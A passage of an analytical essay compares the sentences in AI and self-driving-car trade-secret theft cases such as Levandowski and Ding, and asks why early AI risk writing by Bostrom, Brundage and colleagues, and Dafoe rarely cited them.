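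It's still striking that Ding received a shorter term than Levandowski. Ding went to trial, disguised his copying, lied to an investigator, and took secrets that prosecutors considered important to national security, while Levandowski pleaded guilty to taking one spreadsheet. But in sentencing Levandowski, Alsup considered the wider downloads and wanted to deter others. Far more money was also at stake in the sale of Otto. Zhisuan was a small start-up, and nobody showed that it had built anything from Google's documents.

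Zhang had helped prosecutors, so his sentence can't be compared directly with the other two. Wang has avoided trial by leaving the country, whereas the FBI reached Ding before he could fly out. Levandowski received the longest sentence of the three convicted engineers but was pardoned before serving any of it.

Engineers deciding whether to take files would therefore learn little from the statute about the likely punishment. The sentences courts have imposed range from four to 18 months, and outcomes have depended at least as much on whether the engineers cooperated, fled or had influential friends as on what they took.

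### Claims from xAI and OpenAI

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have since alleged theft too. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in federal court in California, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, shortly before resigning. It also alleged that by then he had accepted a job at its competitor OpenAI and sold about $7 million of xAI stock. If the allegations are true, his case is close to the most common pattern in the CERT studies, in which an employee takes files after accepting a new job.

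xAI sued OpenAI as well the following month. That put it in much the same position as Waymo, which had to prove more against Uber than Levandowski's copying. Both xAI suits are civil.

In a criminal case that became public in October 2026, prosecutors accuse a former engineer on OpenAI's product team of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. A judge ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. The accusation remains unproved. If it is true, file logs like those that helped convict Ding would not have recorded the theft, because a hidden microphone can record conversations without using the company's network.

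## How far AI risk writing used these cases

By February 2018, when Waymo and Uber settled, writers on AI risk were already warning that spies could steal AI code. The car cases offered a well-documented example of how confidential technology leaves a company, but these writers seem to have made little use of it. The evidence is thin, because only one of the best-known early texts is a good test of whether they did.

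### What the early texts mention

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, examines whether the world would be better off if AI developers published their code and research. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveys how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), published later that year, lists research questions about how companies and governments should manage very advanced AI.

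All three texts mention self-driving cars, but for other reasons:

| Text | Latest date of the work | How self-driving cars come up | Google and Apple car cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Web sources last checked in January 2017 | They could prevent many of the 1.2 million road deaths a year | Not mentioned |
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | Attackers could make them crash, for example by altering a stop sign | Not mentioned |
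| Dafoe | August 2018 | They could put drivers out of work | Not mentioned in the introduction or the opening sections on technical progress |

We can't infer anything from Bostrom's omission of these cases, because he first issued the paper as a technical report in 2016 and Waymo did not sue until February 2017. Google had started its arbitration against Levandowski before the lawsuit, but that was private.

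Dafoe had more opportunity to mention the cases, because the FBI had arrested Zhang in July 2018, the month before the agenda came out. But a reference would most likely appear in a later section, on when governments might take control of AI research or close it off, so the cases' absence from the opening sections is weak evidence that the agenda leaves them out.

The report by Brundage and 25 colleagues is the best test of how far AI risk writing used these cases. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, which ended three days before Waymo sued. The group worked on it for another year and added recent events, such as the spread of deepfakes (videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's) in late 2017. By then, Judge Alsup's injunction order and the Stroz report had been public for months. Yet Brundage's report does not mention Levandowski, Waymo, Uber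 or trade secrets. It mentions Apple only as a company that uses differential privacy, a way of learning from many people's data without exposing any one person's.

They do cite other real cases, such as the hackers who stopped a Jeep on a busy highway, the hacking of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and drone attacks by the Islamic State. They also mention the 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists gathered to agree on limits for genetic engineering.

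### How much an absence can prove

One good test cannot speak for a whole field. Suppose someone picks *n* texts at random and none of them mentions the cases. At the usual 95% confidence level, the share of all texts that do mention them could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a single text, the figure is 95%, so the result rules out almost nothing. With ten texts it would fall to 26%, and getting it below 10% would take about 30. These texts are also prominent ones, not a random sample, and the cases may well come up in less prominent writing on computer security.

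The sample also omits some of the texts most likely to mention these cases. These include the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the research organisation RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and further work on securing model weights from 2025 and 2026. Without those texts, the sample cannot show whether later writers used the car engineers, Ding or thefts outside AI as examples.

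These cases may have influenced AI risk work that doesn't cite them. Security staff at AI companies may have studied the Levandowski case and changed their access rules because of it, without publishing anything. The Oxford workshop met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it, so its discussions left only a partial record. Searching for names can also miss related passages. Before *Waymo v. Uber* was filed, Bostrom called the movement of staff and interns between organisations an important way for ideas to spread, which is close to the subject of that suit.

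A citation would not prove much influence either. An author can add a famous lawsuit to a footnote after settling the argument.

### Theft without an example

Brundage and colleagues took theft seriously. They doubted that keeping AI code from spreading could fully prevent its misuse, because people would not follow the restrictions perfectly and determined, well-resourced attackers could get the code through espionage. They also warned that a successful attack on an AI system could give the attacker its trained model. They gave no case of stolen AI code, perhaps because they thought the point was obvious.

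Brundage and colleagues thought that better security could probably reduce the risk from less capable attackers. The Levandowski case would have added an example of someone who did not need the resources of a spy agency because Google had given him a login. Much of that security does nothing against an ordinary employee with access, since it exists to keep out people without a login.

The case also bears on several of the defences they suggested. One was to keep an AI model in its owner's data centres and let customers send it requests, so that nobody outside holds a copy. They pointed out that an outsider might still reconstruct the model by sending it many inputs and studying the answers. They also warned that company insiders might misuse the system. But they did not discuss an employee who copies the model and leaves, which is the closest equivalent to what Levandowski did.

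They also imagined AI chips that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off the chip without first deleting the original. Google was slow to notice Levandowski's download, perhaps partly because it still had every file. With such a chip, a thief could take the model only by removing it from the company's own machines, and someone would notice within minutes.

This would not have protected Google's lidar designs, and it was far from ready even for models. Secure processors cost much more than ordinary ones, and in 2018 the authors knew of none developed specifically for AI.

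A third proposal was to share the most dangerous capabilities only with organisations that met certain standards, such as having established security routines and accepting random inspections. The car cases suggest that meeting such standards might not prevent theft. Even Uber did not dispute in court that Google's precautions were reasonable, and an inspector might well have approved them. Each organisation that joined would also bring in more employees who could later leave for a competitor.

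### Why theft matters to the AI race

Bostrom's paper contains the best reason for AI risk writers to care about theft, although the paper is not about theft. Bostrom worried about a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. If every developer publishes its methods, the leaders end up close together. A leader with rivals close behind risks being overtaken if it pauses for safety work or accepts a safer but slower system. In one of his examples, the safety work takes six months after the rest of the AI is finished, and any team that stops to do it may lose its lead to a less careful one.

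Theft can have the same effect as sharing work with a rival, even though the leader never chose to share it. Say the leader is a year ahead and needs those six months for safety work. If a rival steals enough to catch up by eight months, the lead shrinks to four months, and the leader can no longer finish the safety work first.

How much a theft helps depends on what the files contain. Bostrom sketches a deliberately simple model of AI research in a footnote. Building the AI takes *k* key ideas, which arrive independently. If *r* is the rate at which a researcher comes up with each idea, the chance of having any particular one within *y* years is:

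p = 1 − e^(−ry)

The chance of having all *k* ideas is then p^k. For a group of *n* researchers who share everything, *r* becomes *rn*, so each idea is more likely to arrive in time. Bostrom uses this to show that secrecy favours large groups, because a lone researcher falls further behind the more ideas an AI requires.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much stolen notes could help a rival. In an invented case, the AI requires ten ideas and a small rival has a 50% chance of finding each one in time, so the rival's chance of finding all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If a departing employee brings it eight of them, its chance of finding the other two is 0.5^2, or 25%. The example leaves out that a rival must also understand the ideas and have computing power and data. Still, it suggests why a planning spreadsheet full of solved problems, like the one Levandowski admitted stealing,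 could matter more in a race than a much larger set of circuit drawings.

Bostrom also considered a compromise in which a project publishes freely at first and stops when its AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. He worried that a project able to change its mind could not credibly promise to share the benefits. The car cases raise the more practical problem that stopping publication protects a lead only if the project can then keep its secrets. Google's lidar team had never published freely, and one of its own managers still took 14,000 files. A lab that had spent years encouraging its staff to share would probably find secrecy even harder.

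### Possible reasons for the neglect

If these cases had little influence, as hypothesized, there are several possible reasons. Each has implications that can be partly tested against the record.

**The files were mostly hardware designs.** This may have made the cases harder to recognise as relevant to AI, but it would not have ruled them out, because writers also used examples from outside AI. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with chemicals, biological engineering and cryptography, and discuss ordinary drones at length. The hacked Jeep was not an AI system either. If hardware were the whole explanation, writers should also have paid more attention when someone was accused of taking software. That is harder to check, because Tesla sued Cao over Autopilot code only in 2019 and prosecutors charged Wang in 2023, both after the three early texts.

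**The victims were companies, not the public.** This explanation fits the early texts much better. Dafoe deliberately focuses on extreme risks, partly because markets are less likely to deal with them, and describes the main dangers as harms to people other than those responsible. A company that loses its lidar designs has a strong reason to protect itself and can sue, as Waymo did. Brundage and colleagues included attacks on organisations in their scope, so they could have included a theft from Google, but the incidents they chose mostly threatened drivers, voters or civilians.

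If this explanation is right, interest in theft from companies should grow once a theft could endanger people outside them, and there are signs that it did. Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, warned that hackers might break into organisations developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They also worried about those organisations' suppliers. Their concern was the risk to humanity rather than the companies' profits. They argued that better security could lower that risk by easing the pressure to compete and by making it harder for careless groups to build AGI. This is close to Bostrom's argument about the race, but it concerns theft rather than publication.

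*Waymo v. Uber* ended without a verdict, and nobody proved that Uber used the files, but lack of proof does not seem to be why authors passed over the case. Brundage and colleagues spent about ten pages on AI-based cyberattacks while stating that they knew of no publicly documented one. They also left out a case with better proof of harm, that of Walter Liew, whom a jury had convicted in 2014 over DuPont's pigment process.

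**AI risk writers focused on alignment and openness.** Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several texts of the time reflect this focus by treating the spread of AI mainly as something developers choose. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) described a year of argument over how open AI research should be, with disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community. Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay in that argument which the Future of Life Institute reposted, imagines a careful researcher, Dr. Good, who works out how to build a superintelligence but holds off until she can test it. If her team posts its results on the internet, the reckless Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the machine on first.

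Dr. Amoral does not have to steal anything, because Dr. Good's team publishes its work. If he hired one of her engineers, who brought the plans along, the outcome would be just as bad, but not publishing wouldn't prevent it. It was natural at the time to worry more about publication, since a thief gains little by taking what a company is about to publish. According to Bostrom, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work and sometimes released the code. Bostrom added that companies working on particular applications tended to be more secretive, and the car projects were a good example.

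Other concerns also drew the debate away from theft. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) deals with how developers can support their claims that an AI system is safe, secure, fair or respectful of privacy, and how outsiders can check those claims. It treats the developer as the party that has to earn trust, whereas the developer was the victim in the car cases.

A preoccupation with other subjects can't be the full explanation, because some people in the same community already had theft in mind and could have used the car cases. Brundage and colleagues discussed espionage, stolen data and copy-proof chips in 2018. By 2019 Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser were writing about careers in information security as a way to reduce catastrophic risks.

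Writers may have been waiting for convictions, which came late. Levandowski pleaded guilty in March 2020 and Zhang in August 2022. If so, they should have started citing Levandowski from 2020 onwards, but confirming that would take a wider check of later texts. The explanation is weak for the 2018 report, which readily used news stories and recent events that no court had ruled on. Judge Alsup had also already found compelling evidence that Levandowski took the files, which is stronger support than most news stories have.

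### The hacker and the colleague

Another explanation, which seems at least as good as these five, is that writers on AI security pictured the thief as an outsider. Ladish and Heim's abstract describes hacking by "advanced threat actors", a term that usually means governments and other highly skilled hacking groups. Brundage and colleagues wrote of actors with the resources for espionage. Someone picturing such attackers would look for lessons in state hacking operations, not in a dispute between two California companies over an engineer.

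Focusing on theft by governments can mislead a company about where to spend its effort, because the engineers in the car cases already had access, and so did Ding. The focus is understandable, since governments would have a strong motive to steal AGI if it would bring enormous power, and they can do things that a single engineer can't. But a government can also recruit an employee, so a spy may also be an insider.

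A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ladish and Heim's post doubted that theft mattered much, because they thought very little of the research that advances AI passes between researchers through espionage. That was probably true while companies published so much, and the car cases don't refute it, since nobody proved that a competitor's product had benefited. The commenter made an exception for misaligned AI systems, which "should not be leaked". This exception matters because such a system could do harm as soon as someone ran it.

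The most convincing of these explanations are that the thefts posed no obvious danger to the public and that writers had outside attackers in mind. The debate over openness probably added to the neglect, especially before 2018. Together, these reasons would also explain why theft from AI companies later became a major subject without much need for the old cases. The models had become more dangerous, so the argument no longer depended on examples from the car industry.

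### Way of the Future

Levandowski's link to debates about advanced AI was his church. In 2015, while still at Google, he set up a religious non-profit called Way of the Future. Its purpose, according to its founding documents, was to develop and promote a godhead based on artificial intelligence. The church became widely known in the autumn of 2017, during Waymo's suit against Uber. Levandowski said in interviews that AI would become far more intelligent than people and eventually take charge, and that he wanted the transition to go smoothly.

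This was much closer to the concerns of AI risk writers than the lidar files were. Bostrom's "control problem" is how to design a very advanced AI so that it does what its designers intend. Levandowski made a similar prediction about how capable AI would become, but he thought people should prepare to give up control on good terms. Because he was a prominent engineer who planned to worship such an AI, he was an obvious subject for an article on superintelligence.

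The omission of Levandowski's church is only weak evidence that AI risk writers' attention was elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues also left it out, though it had been in the news for months when they published. But they had little reason to include it, because they had set aside the long-term effects of superhuman AI as mostly outside their scope.

The church had no known connection with the theft. None of the 33 criminal counts concerned it, and the files Levandowski downloaded would not have helped anyone build a superintelligence. The church may have drawn attention away from the more useful part of his story, because people remember an AI god more easily than server logs. Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020, a few months after his sentencing, and gave its remaining money, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. In 2023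 he said he was reviving it.
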